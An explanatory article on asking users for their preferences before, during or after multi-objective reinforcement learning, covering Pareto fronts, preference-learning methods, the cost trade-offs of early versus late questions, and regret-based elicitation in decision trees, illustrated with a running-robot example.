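# Asking users for their preferences during multi-objective policy learning or after it

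## Asking before, during or after training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually improves its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each reward consists of several numbers because the task has several conflicting aims. Usually no single policy is then best for everybody, because users want different trade-offs between these aims. A system can ask users which trade-off they want before, during or after training.

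A running robot makes a convenient example. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis from Delft, worked with a simulated cheetah that earns one reward for moving forward and pays a penalty for large control actions. Suppose that training could produce five gaits for such a robot, with these (invented) scores out of 10:

| Gait | Speed | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
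| Sprint | 9 | 1 |
| Trot | 6 | 6 |
| Amble | 4 | 7 |
| Walk | 2 | 9 |
| Stumble | 5 | 5 |

No user should prefer the stumble to the trot, which is faster and uses less energy. The choice among the other four gaits depends on the user's taste or on what the robot is for.

### Return vectors, fronts and coverage sets

The usual formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T(s,a,s')$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $\gamma$ a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mu$ the distribution of starting states. These are the same as in the single-objective case,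 but the reward function $\mathbf{R}$ returns $d \geq 2$ numbers at each step, one per objective.

The return vector of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total reward it collects on average:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the list of rewards received at step $t$. For the trot the return vector is (6, 6). A utility function $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ turns a return vector into a single number, which measures how much the user values it. The weakest assumption anyone makes about $u$ is that it increases in every objective: more speed at no cost in energy is always an improvement. Under that assumption some comparisons need no user at all. Policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates $\pi'$ when it is at least as good on every objective and better on one:

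$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff (\forall i: V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'}) \wedge (\exists i: V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'})$$

With $\Pi$ for the set of all policies, the Pareto front is what remains after every dominated policy has gone:

$$PF = \Pi \setminus \{\pi : \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \text{ for some } \pi' \in \Pi\}$$

In the example that means every gait except the stumble.

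A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function considered possible. Formally, for every such $u$ there is a $\pi$ in the set with $u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})$ for all $\pi'$ in $\Pi$. How many policies it needs depends on how much one assumes about $u$. The most common assumption is a weighted sum,

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi},$$

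where the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds the importance of each objective and its entries add up to 1. Write $w$ for the weight on speed and $1-w$ for the weight on energy. The sprint is then worth $1+8w$, the trot 6, the amble $7-3w$ and the walk $9-7w$. The walk wins when $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43), the sprint wins above 0.625, and the trot wins in between. The amble never wins, so three policies cover every linear user.

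Not every user has a linear utility function, though. Someone whose robot must score at least 7 on energy to last a shift, and who beyond that wants speed, will choose the amble. If the robot may pick its gait at random, it can do better than the amble on average. Trotting on half its days and walking on the other half averages (4, 7.5), which dominates the amble. Hayes and colleagues give the general result that, with random mixing, a coverage set for linear users is enough to build one for all increasing utility functions. But mixing only helps a user who cares about averages, because on its trotting days the robot still scores 6 on energy and runs out of power before the shift ends.

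### What the user has to judge

Asking before training takes the least computation. The user supplies a weight vector, the reward collapses into one number, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds one policy. But the user has to choose abstract weights. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. In the robot example, a user who has not seen the gaits cannot know which changes in weight matter. Raising the weight on speed from 0.45 to 0.60 changes nothing, because the trot is best at both settings, but raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 replaces the trot with the sprint, and the energy score drops from 6 to 1.

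The person who sets the weights is often an engineer, who trains a policy, looks at its behaviour, adjusts the reward and trains again until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that an acceptable policy may still be far from the best available. They cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. One research group got acceptable results by training on a single combined reward, but a later study that tried several utility functions with various parameters found better policies.

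In front-first selection, which the literature also calls *a posteriori*, the system approximates the whole front, and after training the user chooses among finished policies with known return vectors. There may be a great many of these policies, and with random mixing there are usually infinitely many, so choosing one is a search problem of its own and can still take many questions. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, designed methods for this stage that put a series of queries to the user. Each query is a single question, such as which of two outcomes is better. The methods show only return vectors that some policy achieves, on the grounds that impossible options would waste questions and raise false hopes.

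Interleaved elicitation alternates queries with training, so that each answer guides what the system computes next. The user therefore judges partly trained policies. Zeng notes that untrained agents act too noisily for feedback to be meaningful, and so trains for a fixed number of iterations before asking the first question. After this seeding phase, the user sees the current undominated policies in every round and picks a favourite. Many interactive systems begin with a similar phase.

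A user's answer about a half-trained policy can still be useful after the policy has improved, because utility depends on the return vector, not on the policy that produced it. If the user prefers a clumsy trot at (4, 4) to a clumsy sprint at (5, 1), the preference between those two vectors still holds when both gaits have improved. It may become less relevant, though, because the finished sprint may reach (9, 1), which the user hasn't been asked about. Whether an early answer does harm depends on what the system discards because of it, and that risk has to be weighed against the effort of training policies nobody will use.

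### How the middle option entered the field

Roijers and colleagues' 2013 survey described three situations in which a multi-objective method is useful. In the first, the weights become known only after planning, for instance when they are set by the market price of pollution credits. In the second, the user picks a policy from the set without ever stating weights. In the third, the weights are known from the start but the utility function is non-linear, so the standard single-objective algorithms fail. The user does not answer questions during training in any of the three.

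The idea was already around. Hayes and colleagues credit it to a 2011 article by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, which proposed letting users specify their preferences interactively during learning. Vamplew was also a co-author of the 2013 survey, yet the idea only got a scenario of its own in the practical guide, which extended the list to six:

| Scenario | When the preference arrives | What training produces |
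|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | Before training | One policy |
| Interactive decision support | During training, through queries | One policy |
| Unknown utility function | After training, as an explicit function | A coverage set |
| Decision support | After training, as the user's own choice | A coverage set |
| Dynamic utility function | Repeatedly, as preferences change | A set to switch between |
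| Review and adjust | After training, with a second look before use | A coverage set, open to revision |

(A set to switch between need not be a collection of separate programs; a preference-conditioned policy, one network that takes the weight vector as an input, can play the same part.)

In the following years, Vamplew and colleagues developed Q-steering, an early system that resembled the interactive approach. The user names a target point, say speed 5 and energy 7, and the agent mixes simpler policies to bring its average reward as close to the target as possible. After seeing what the simpler policies achieve, the user can move the target, and the agent adapts at once.

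Hayes and colleagues give two reasons for interacting with users during training. Users can decide with better information, because by then the agent has discovered which trade-offs are achievable, and learning can converge earlier on what they want. Better information is a reason to ask during training rather than before it, but not rather than afterwards, since a finished front informs the user better than a half-finished one. The case for asking during training instead of afterwards therefore depends entirely on earlier convergence.

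The value of asking users during training depends on whether the system is already in use while it learns. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, give the example of ambulances that go out on real calls while the agent is still comparing ways to deploy them. Every day spent on a strategy the user dislikes is then a real loss, whereas in a simulator it wastes only computation. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that interaction merges the learning and selection phases, which most of the field treats as separate.

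### From answers to a utility estimate

Most interactive systems, and many that ask afterwards, rely on pairwise comparisons. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that comparisons such as "I prefer A to B" are easier to state and more stable over time than numerical ratings, which people find unnatural to give and which vary with mood and even the weather.

With a linear utility function the arithmetic is short. Suppose the user sees the trot (6, 6) and the sprint (9, 1) and prefers the trot. Then

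$$6w + 6(1-w) \geq 9w + 1(1-w) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 6 \geq 1 + 8w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w \leq 0.625.$$

Before the answer, $w$ could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. One comparison has removed the top three eighths of that range, including every weight at which the sprint is best. If the user next prefers the trot to the walk, then $6 \geq 9 - 7w$, so $w \geq 3/7$. The weight now lies between about 0.43 and 0.625, and the trot is the best gait throughout that interval, so the system can stop asking without knowing the exact weight. With more objectives, an answer that favours $a$ over $b$ likewise leaves only the weight vectors with $\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{V}^{a} - \mathbf{V}^{b}) \geq 0$.

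With a hard cut, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the right gait. For example, a user whose true weight on speed is 0.65 values the sprint at 6.2 and the trot at 6.0, a difference small enough to misjudge. A softer method shifts probability between weight vectors without eliminating any. The interactive Thompson sampling algorithm of Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowe (2017), which learns about the environment and the user at the same time, does this with Bayesian logistic regression.

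The other weakness is that the model is linear. The GUTS algorithm (Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling), from the 2018 bandit paper, was tested on a deliberately difficult case. A bandit is a learning problem without states, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. Three of the five arms matter here, with average rewards (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The simulated user's utility is proportional to the product of the two rewards, so the balanced arm is best, with a utility of 1 compared with about 0.56 for each of the lopsided ones. A linear model can't fit this user's answers, even when they are honest, because no single weight satisfies both preferences. Preferring (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9) requires a weight of at least 0.625 on the first objective, while preferring it to (0.9, 0.1) requires a weight of at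 most 0.375.

A Gaussian process avoids the commitment to a formula. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the utilities of any finite list of return vectors follow a joint normal distribution. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, worked out how to train one on comparisons. Before any answers, every return vector has expected utility zero. A kernel function sets how strongly the utilities of two vectors move together, for instance

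$$K(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{v}') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}' \rVert^2\right),$$

so that similar outcomes have similar utilities. The user perceives each utility with some normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is therefore

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{V}^a) - u(\mathbf{V}^b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

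where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a coin toss, and a gap of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ gives 84%. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting distribution by one such factor per answer. The result is no longer exactly normal, so Chu and Ghahramani find its peak and fit a normal distribution there. From that they can read off a mean and a variance for any return vector, including ones the user has never seen.

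In the robot example, let $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and suppose the user again prefers the trot to the sprint. The exact calculation is manageable for one comparison. The trot's expected utility rises from 0 to 0.49 and the sprint's falls to −0.49, while the standard deviation of each shrinks from 1 to 0.87. The amble wasn't part of the comparison, but it resembles the trot, so its expected utility rises to 0.31 and its standard deviation falls to 0.95. The walk is too different to be affected much, with an expected utility of 0.04 and a standard deviation still about 1. The answer rules out none of the gaits, and under the model there is a 79% chance that the user would answer the same question the same way again. The walk is an obvious candidate for the next query because the answer reveals least about it.

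*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) lists this built-in estimate of uncertainty among the method's main advantages, along with not having to assume linear utility. However, a plain Gaussian process does not include the basic assumption that users prefer more of each objective to less. GUTS enforces this outside the model by removing dominated arms and never asking the user to compare a pair in which one dominates the other. Zintgraf and colleagues start with an initial guess that utility is linear and increasing, then drop it after the first few queries because it helps early but hinders learning later.

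To decide when to ask, GUTS draws two random guesses at the arms' average rewards and at the utility function. It asks the user only if the guesses give different best arms and the data show that those two arms really differ. On the five-arm problem, it learned to choose the balanced arm, unlike the linear method. On random problems with 20 arms and curved utility functions, its cumulative loss of utility after 500 choices was 16.9% higher than that of an algorithm given the user's utility function from the start. When Roijers and colleagues made it wait at least 20 choices between queries, it asked about a seventh as many questions, and the excess grew to 41.2%.

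These users were simulated, and their errors came from the same distribution the model assumes, which favours the method. In three of the runs with the largest errors, a string of wrong answers led GUTS towards an inferior arm. Its uncertainty then rose, it asked more questions, and in two of the three runs it recovered before the end.

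## What late questions cost and what early questions risk

Front-first selection needs a policy for every trade-off a user might want, and the usual way to cover the range is an even grid of weight vectors. Cut the total weight of 1 into $H$ equal parts and distribute them among $m$ objectives in every possible way. Each distribution corresponds to a row of $H$ units with $m-1$ dividers placed among them, so the number of weight vectors is

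$$N = \binom{H+m-1}{m-1}.$$

*The MOEADr Package* (2018), which documents software for evolutionary optimisation, gives the example of 18 divisions and three objectives, which make 190 weight vectors. With $H = 20$, so that weights move in steps of 0.05, the grid grows like this:

| Objectives | Weight vectors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 231 |
| 4 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 10,626 |
| 17 | about 7.3 billion |

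Hayes and colleagues mention a real case like the one in the last row, a study of military purchasing that considered some seventeen objectives for a single tank.

### The break-even point

Suppose that each of the $N$ policies costs $c$ to train. Front-first selection then costs $Nc$. Under interleaved elicitation, the system gives every policy a fraction $s$ of its training, asks the user, and finishes only a fraction $r$ of the policies. The total is

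$$Nc\,\bigl(s + (1-s)\,r\bigr).$$

Suppose there are two objectives, so $N = 21$, with a seeding phase of 5%, as in some experiments with simulated robots, and the user's answers narrow the field to a fifth. Interleaving then takes $21c \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2) = 5.04c$, which is $15.96c$ less than the $21c$ needed for the whole front. Narrowing the field to a fifth takes at least three comparisons, because each answer can at best halve it.

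Seeding requires a minimum amount of training, however good the user's answers are. With five objectives, 5% of the training for 10,626 runs takes as much work as 531 complete runs, and all of it happens before the first question. Interleaving over the full grid is then about as impractical as training the whole front. A system with many objectives has to seed far fewer trade-offs and add new ones near those the user's answers favor.

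The saving also has to pay for mistakes. Let $e$ be the probability that pruning removes the user's best policy, and $L$ the loss when that happens, in the same units as $c$. Let $q$ be the extra cost of asking and waiting during training. (Only the extra counts, since front-first selection usually needs questions too. Machines standing idle until the user replies would be an example.) For one user, interleaving pays only while

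$$eL + q < Nc\,(1-s)(1-r).$$

The right-hand side is the saving, $15.96c$ in the example. If a training run costs \$500 and the wrong policy would cost the user \$20,000 over the life of the robot, $L$ is $40c$. If we ignore $q$, interleaving is worthwhile when $e$ is below about 40%. If the wrong policy would cost \$2 million, the limit on $e$ is 0.4%.

Pruning can go wrong even when the user answers every question correctly. For a user of the running robot whose weight on speed is 0.9, the finished sprint is worth 8.2 and the finished trot 6. But sprinting may be slow to learn, and after 5% of its training the sprint might score only (2, 1) while the trot has reached (4, 4). Every user would prefer the trot at that stage because it is better on both objectives, so the answer gives no information about this user's weights. If the system then drops the sprint, the user loses 2.2 points of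 utility. Had the question come after more seeding, the scores might have been (6, 1) and (5, 5), and the user would have preferred the sprint, by 5.5 to 5.

Slow learners like this sprint are the expensive case. Mistakes between two nearly equal policies are probably more common, but they cost little.

More seeding therefore lowers $e$, but it also lowers the saving, because the system spends the additional training on all $N$ policies, including the ones it will abandon. In the example each additional percentage point of seeding costs $0.168c$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $e$ is 20% at the 5% mark and halves with every further five points, and that $L$ is $40c$:

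| Seeding $s$ | Risk $e$ | Training cost | Expected loss $eL$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | $5.04c$ | $8c$ | $13.04c$ |
| 10% | 10% | $5.88c$ | $4c$ | $9.88c$ |
| 15% | 5% | $6.72c$ | $2c$ | $8.72c$ |
| 20% | 2.5% | $7.56c$ | $1c$ | $8.56c$ |
| 25% | 1.25% | $8.40c$ | $0.5c$ | $8.90c$ |

Under these assumptions, the best of the five choices is to seed for 20% of training, four times as long as the setting with the lowest training cost. With a smaller $L$, the best time to ask moves earlier. Keeping a larger fraction $r$ of the policies also reduces the risk of asking early. It costs more per policy than seeding, but the system spends that money only on trade-offs that the answers have not yet counted against.

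### Several users

The comparison so far assumes one user. If every new user needs a separate interleaved run, four users take $20.16c$ and five take $25.2c$, so learning the full front, which takes $21c$, takes less from the fifth user on. A user who changes their mind after training also needs a new interleaved run, whereas an agent with the full front can switch policies.

Separate runs are wasteful, though, because they repeat a seeding phase that is the same for every user. If users share it, seeding takes $1.05c$ once and each user adds $3.99c$, so five users need exactly $21c$, the same as finishing every policy. When each user needs a fraction $r$ of the policies finished, the two totals are equal at $1/r$ users, however long the seeding lasts.

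Even this estimate is too high if the system keeps the policies it has finished, since users with similar tastes need some of the same ones. If each of five users needs a random fifth of the policies, together they need about 67% of them on average, which reduces the total training to roughly $14.5c$. With this reuse, interleaving never takes more training than learning the whole front, however many users there are.

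The risk of pruning grows with the number of users, because each of them can lose their best policy. Interleaving saves the five users about $6.5c$ in total, or $1.3c$ each, so it is worthwhile only if $eL$ is below $1.3c$ per user. The limit for a single user was $15.96c$. With $L = 40c$, the tolerable risk drops from 40% for one user to about 3% for five.

### When one policy serves many weights

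All of these figures assume that every weight vector requires a full training run. This is often false, partly because neighbouring weight vectors frequently have the same best policy. On the 21-point grid for the running robot, the walk is best at nine points, the trot at four and the sprint at eight, so 21 runs would produce three different policies. *Multi-Objective Optimization with Quantum-Annealing-Inspired Algorithms* (2026), which studies optimisation rather than policy learning, also found experimentally that the number of distinct Pareto-optimal solutions grew much more slowly than the number of weight vectors.

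Optimistic Linear Support takes advantage of this by choosing each weight vector based on the policies it has already found. For the robot, it first solves the problem with speed weights of 0 and 1, which gives the walk and the sprint. Their utilities, $9-7w$ and $1+8w$, are equal at $w = 8/15$, where both are about 5.27. A new policy could improve most on the current set at that weight, so the method solves the problem there and finds the trot, which has a utility of 6. The trot ties with the walk at $w = 3/7$ and with the sprint at $w = 5/8$. Solving at those two weights finds nothing better, and because the best achievable utility is a convex function of the weights, nothing better can exist between them either. The method therefore gets an exact answer in five solves, whereas the grid needs 21 and could still miss a policy that is best only between two of its points.

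Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, reduced the number of full solves to one. They assume a finite problem with known transition probabilities. The return vectors of all its policies, including randomised ones, then fill a convex polytope. Every corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Li and colleagues proved that two corners joined by an edge almost always come from policies that differ in only one state. Their algorithm solves one weighted problem to find a corner of the front. It then evaluates every policy that differs from that corner's policy in one state, moves to the neighbours that belong to the front, and repeats until it has visited every corner of the front.

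With 8 states and 7 actions there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 such neighbours. Evaluating a policy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one, so the method is faster than Optimistic Linear Support, which solves a new optimisation problem at every step. In tests with 5 and 8 states, the method found the complete front every time. When Li and colleagues enlarged the problems slightly, the running time of Optimistic Linear Support rose steeply, while that of their method stayed manageable.

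So the computation needed for an exact front depends on the number of corners, not on the fineness of a grid. This helps only if there are few corners, and the number of deterministic policies they could come from grows exponentially with the number of states. The tests were also tiny, and the method requires knowing the environment in advance. A running robot has continuous positions and velocities, and the learner isn't told beforehand what the robot's movements will do.

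### Sharing experience between trade-offs

When the environment is unknown, much of training goes into finding out how it responds to actions. The weights describe what the user values, and changing them doesn't affect where a robot's leg ends up after a given command. Every recorded step can therefore help to compute the best policy for any weight vector.

*Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) gives a guarantee for asking users after exploration. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose developers cannot know whether the next passenger will want a steady ride or fast acceleration. In preference-free exploration, the agent gathers all its data before it learns how the user weights the objectives. It must then compute a nearly optimal policy for whatever weights it receives, even the most difficult ones, without collecting more data.

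During exploration, the algorithm sets all the weights to zero, so the agent's only reward is a bonus for each combination of state and action. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries that combination more often, which leads the agent towards the parts of the environment it knows least. Once the user provides the weights, the algorithm combines them with the estimated transition probabilities and calculates a policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step of an episode to the first. The exploration bonus is set larger than the planning bonus to keep the error for any weight vector within a constant multiple of the uncertainty left after exploration.

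To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy for every weight vector at once, the number of episodes required is at most about

$$\min\{m, |S|\}\cdot\frac{|S|\,|A|\,\tau^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The number of trade-offs, $N$, does not appear. Between two objectives and five, the grid grows 506-fold while this bound grows by a factor of 2.5.

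Covering infinitely many weight vectors takes so little data because almost identical weights give almost identical utilities, so estimates that hold on a sufficiently fine grid hold everywhere. To keep the total probability of failure below $\delta$ on a grid of $N$ points, it is enough that each point fails with probability at most $\delta/N$, and the data needed for this grow only with the logarithm of $N$. Since $N$ grows roughly exponentially with the number of objectives $m$, its logarithm grows roughly linearly, which gives the factor $m$. Once there are more objectives than states, it takes less data to make the estimates good enough for every possible reward function, so the factor stops growing at $|S|$.

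Wu and colleagues also offered a proof that no algorithm could avoid the factor $m$, but *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) identified a flaw in it. When the weights add up to 1, all the actions in the supposedly hard example differ in value by at most $2\epsilon/m$, so a learner hardly needs to tell them apart. The guarantee itself does not depend on this proof and remains valid, but it may be too pessimistic. Wang proved that with a simulator that can start from any state, the data needed grow in proportion to $1 + \ln m$, again up to a limit set by the number of states, and that no method can do much better. This factor is 2.6 for five objectives and 3.8 for seventeen.

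A similar result holds for an agent that cannot jump to a chosen state and has to learn from whole episodes. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) considers $M$ reward functions known in advance, which could correspond to the points of a grid of weight vectors. Learning each one separately would take $M$ times as much data as learning one. The paper's algorithm keeps one shared model of the environment and, for each reward function, an optimistic and a cautious estimate of what its current policies achieve. It more often pursues the reward functions whose two estimates are furthest apart. The amount of data needed grows with $\log M$, so increasing the number of weight vectors from 21 to 10,626 roughly triples it.

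### What the guarantees leave out

The bound of Wu and colleagues assumes a finite set of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, transition probabilities that stay the same, and known rewards between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the user's utility adds up step by step. The formula that combines the objectives at each step can be something other than a weighted sum, as long as its result stays between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly enough with the weights. But no step-by-step formula can express the preference of the user whose robot must finish its shift with at least 7 on energy, because that preference is about a total.

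*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends the idea to Tchebycheff utilities, a family of non-linear utilities that rank policies by their largest weighted shortfall from the best score achievable on each objective. For the robot, those best scores are 9 and 9. With weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on energy, the amble's largest shortfall is 1.5, while the trot's and the walk's are both 2.1, so the amble ranks first, though no weighted sum selects it. Here too the agent can explore once for all weight vectors. The bound is larger than for a single known weight vector by a factor of the episode length squared, so exploring once is worthwhile only when the agent must serve many trade-offs.

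All these results count data but not computation, which is a more serious limitation for comparing early and late questions. The method of Wu and colleagues has to plan again for every weight vector, and Wang explicitly leaves computation out. If experience comes from a real robot or real patients, collecting data may take nearly all the resources, and then learning the full front takes hardly more than learning one policy. In a fast simulator, updating a neural network may take more resources than collecting data, and these theorems do not cover those updates.

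The break-even calculation can take this into account. Let a fraction $\varphi$ of the cost of each run be data collection that all trade-offs can share, and suppose that both approaches collect the shared data in full. Pruning can then save only on the remainder:

$$Nc\,(1-\varphi)(1-s)(1-r).$$

If $\varphi$ is 0.8, the saving in the 21-policy example falls from $15.96c$ to about $3.2c$. With $L = 40c$, the highest acceptable risk of losing the best policy falls from 40% to 8%.

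Networks that share learning across trade-offs can also reduce the compute needed. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured this directly for a language model in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, training a seven-billion-parameter model to balance harmlessness against helpfulness. Eleven separate runs, one for each weight vector they evaluated, took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours each. A single preference-conditioned policy took 8.95 hours, and its front matched or exceeded that of the separate models. At $s = 0.05$ and $r = 0.2$, interleaving the eleven separate runs would have taken about 24.5 hours, nearly three times as long as training the single policy. Asking questions while training the shared policy could save at most part of those 8.95 hours.

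## Decision trees and Markov decision processes solved while asking

Asking early is least risky when the system already knows how its environment responds to every action. It can then calculate each policy's value exactly, so the user never has to judge half-trained policies, and only the user's utility function is unknown. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) presents a way to ask about this function while solving a decision tree.

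A decision tree alternates choices with chance events and ends in payoffs, such as profits. Benabbou and Perny's example starts with a choice between two options. A chance event follows, then a second choice between two options, then another chance event that settles the payoff. A policy fixes the first choice and the choice at each later decision the user might face, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Each policy amounts to a lottery $\ell$, a list of payoffs $x_k$ with probabilities $p_k$, and the user wants the highest expected utility:

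$$f(\ell,u)=\sum_k p_k\,u(x_k)$$

This is a weighted sum, like the one for the running robot, but with the probabilities in place of the return vector and the unknown utilities in place of the weights, so every possible payoff is in effect a separate objective.

### Removing policies that are best for nobody

Let $U$ be the set of admissible utility functions, meaning all those that agree with the user's answers so far. Before the first question, $U$ contains every function that increases with the payoff. The system can remove a lottery $\ell_0$ from a set $L$ if, for every function in $U$, some other lottery in $L$ has a higher expected utility:

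$$\min_{u\in U}\,\max_{\ell\in L}\,\bigl[f(\ell,u)-f(\ell_0,u)\bigr]>0$$

A different lottery may be better for each utility function, just as the robot's walk is better than its amble for some users with linear utility functions and its trot is better than the amble for the rest.

The algorithm starts with the last decisions and works backwards. At each decision, it collects the lotteries kept at later decisions, removes those that aren't best for any function in $U$, and passes on the rest. It can discard part of a policy this early because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If the user reaches a decision with probability 0.5 and another choice there would be worth 0.1 more, switching to it improves the whole policy by 0.05, whatever happens elsewhere in the tree.

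One of the late decisions in the example is between a lottery that pays 9 or 18 and another that pays 9 or 2. No user wants the second. Another decision is harder. One option pays 19 with probability 0.95 and 3 otherwise, while the other pays 5 with probability 0.55 and 16 otherwise. Most people would take the first, but a very cautious user, for whom 5 is worth more than about 91% of what 19 is worth, might not. Both options therefore stay. Of the eight policies, three remain possibly optimal before any question (the names are added here):

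| Policy | Lowest payoff | Chance of 16 or more | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 13.5% | 9.3 |
| Middle | 5 | 55% | 12.4 |
| Bold | 3 | 80% | 16.5 |

When only three policies survive, the system could list them and let the user choose. But each additional round of choices squares the number of policies and then doubles it, so 8 policies become 128 with one more round and 32,768 with two. Benabbou and Perny point out that in some trees every policy is best for some user. Such a tree with $d$ rounds has on the order of $2^{2^d}$ possibly optimal policies. With nine rounds there are $2^{511}$, a 154-digit number. No computer can list them all, so the system has to ask the user about their preferences before it finishes the search.

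### Minimax regret as a stopping rule

To decide when it has asked enough, the algorithm uses minimax regret. The maximum regret of a lottery is the most utility the user could lose by accepting it:

$$MR(\ell,L,U)=\max_{\ell'\in L}\,\max_{u\in U}\,\bigl[f(\ell',u)-f(\ell,u)\bigr]$$

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any lottery in $L$ offers. The running robot shows how it changes with the answers. If the weight $w$ on speed can be anything from 0 to 1, the trot's maximum regret is 3, because a user who cares only about speed would get 9 from the sprint instead of 6, and one who cares only about energy would get 9 from the walk. The other gaits could disappoint the user more:

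| Gait | Before any question | After "trot over sprint" | After "trot over walk" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Trot | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Amble | 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Walk | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

After the first answer, the walk has the smallest maximum regret, even though the user praised the trot, because the user may still care only about energy. After the second answer, the trot's maximum regret is zero, so the system can stop.

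Benabbou and Perny apply this rule at every decision in a decision tree. They scale utilities from 0 to 1 and let $\delta$ be the loss the user is willing to accept. If no path through the tree contains more than $\eta$ decisions, the algorithm asks questions at each decision until minimax regret is at most $\delta/\eta$. It then keeps only the lottery with the smallest maximum regret and moves back towards the start. Each decision on a path adds at most $\delta/\eta$ to the loss, so the final policy is within $\delta$ of the best one. Because the algorithm keeps only one lottery from each later decision, it never compares more lotteries than there are options at the current decision.

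The system asks about one payoff at a time rather than whole policies, because Benabbou and Perny consider lotteries with many payoffs too hard to compare. It picks the payoff whose utility is least certain and asks the user to choose between getting it for sure and a gamble that gives the best payoff with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is $\lambda$, so setting $\lambda$ to the middle of the range of the payoff's possible utilities halves that range whichever way the user answers.

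In the example, the system reaches the decision between "19 or 3" and "5 or 16" and asks whether the user would rather have 5 for certain or a coin toss between 0 and 20. If the user prefers the coin toss, $u(5)$ is at most 0.5. Benabbou and Perny report that this answer rules out the middle policy and then, at the first decision, the cautious one, so a single question solves the tree. One answer can be enough only if utility functions are smooth, as in the paper's implementation, which builds them from a few standard curves. If utility could jump between 5 and 6, a user might value 6 almost as highly as 19 but 5 only half as much, and the cautious policy would still be best for that user.

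### When discarding is safe

A truthful answer only removes functions from $U$. A lottery that was not best under any function in the larger set is also not best under any function in the smaller one, so later answers cannot make an earlier removal wrong. The algorithm can therefore discard policies before asking most of its questions.

The argument assumes that $U$ always contains the user's real utility function, which is no longer true after a wrong answer. Suppose a very cautious user, for whom $u(5)$ is 0.95, picks the coin toss by mistake. The system then rules out values of $u(5)$ above 0.5. Every later question about this payoff uses a $\lambda$ from the remaining range, starting with 0.25, then 0.375 and so on. The user's truthful answers push the estimate up towards 0.5 but never contradict the mistake.

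Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier (2013), in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, warn that the set of admissible rewards may easily collapse when answers are wrong. They replace the hard limits with a logistic model that allows for errors, and refit it to many random resamples of the answers to get a confidence interval for each prediction. The system uses the prediction when the interval lies entirely on one side of 50%, and asks the user otherwise. In their experiments, this reduced the value by less than 1% on average, compared with asking the user about every comparison.

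When the dynamics are known and somebody notices a mistake, the system can quickly correct it by discarding the suspicious answer and solving the tree again. Solving took about a minute for the largest trees in Benabbou and Perny's tests.

### What the additional questions buy

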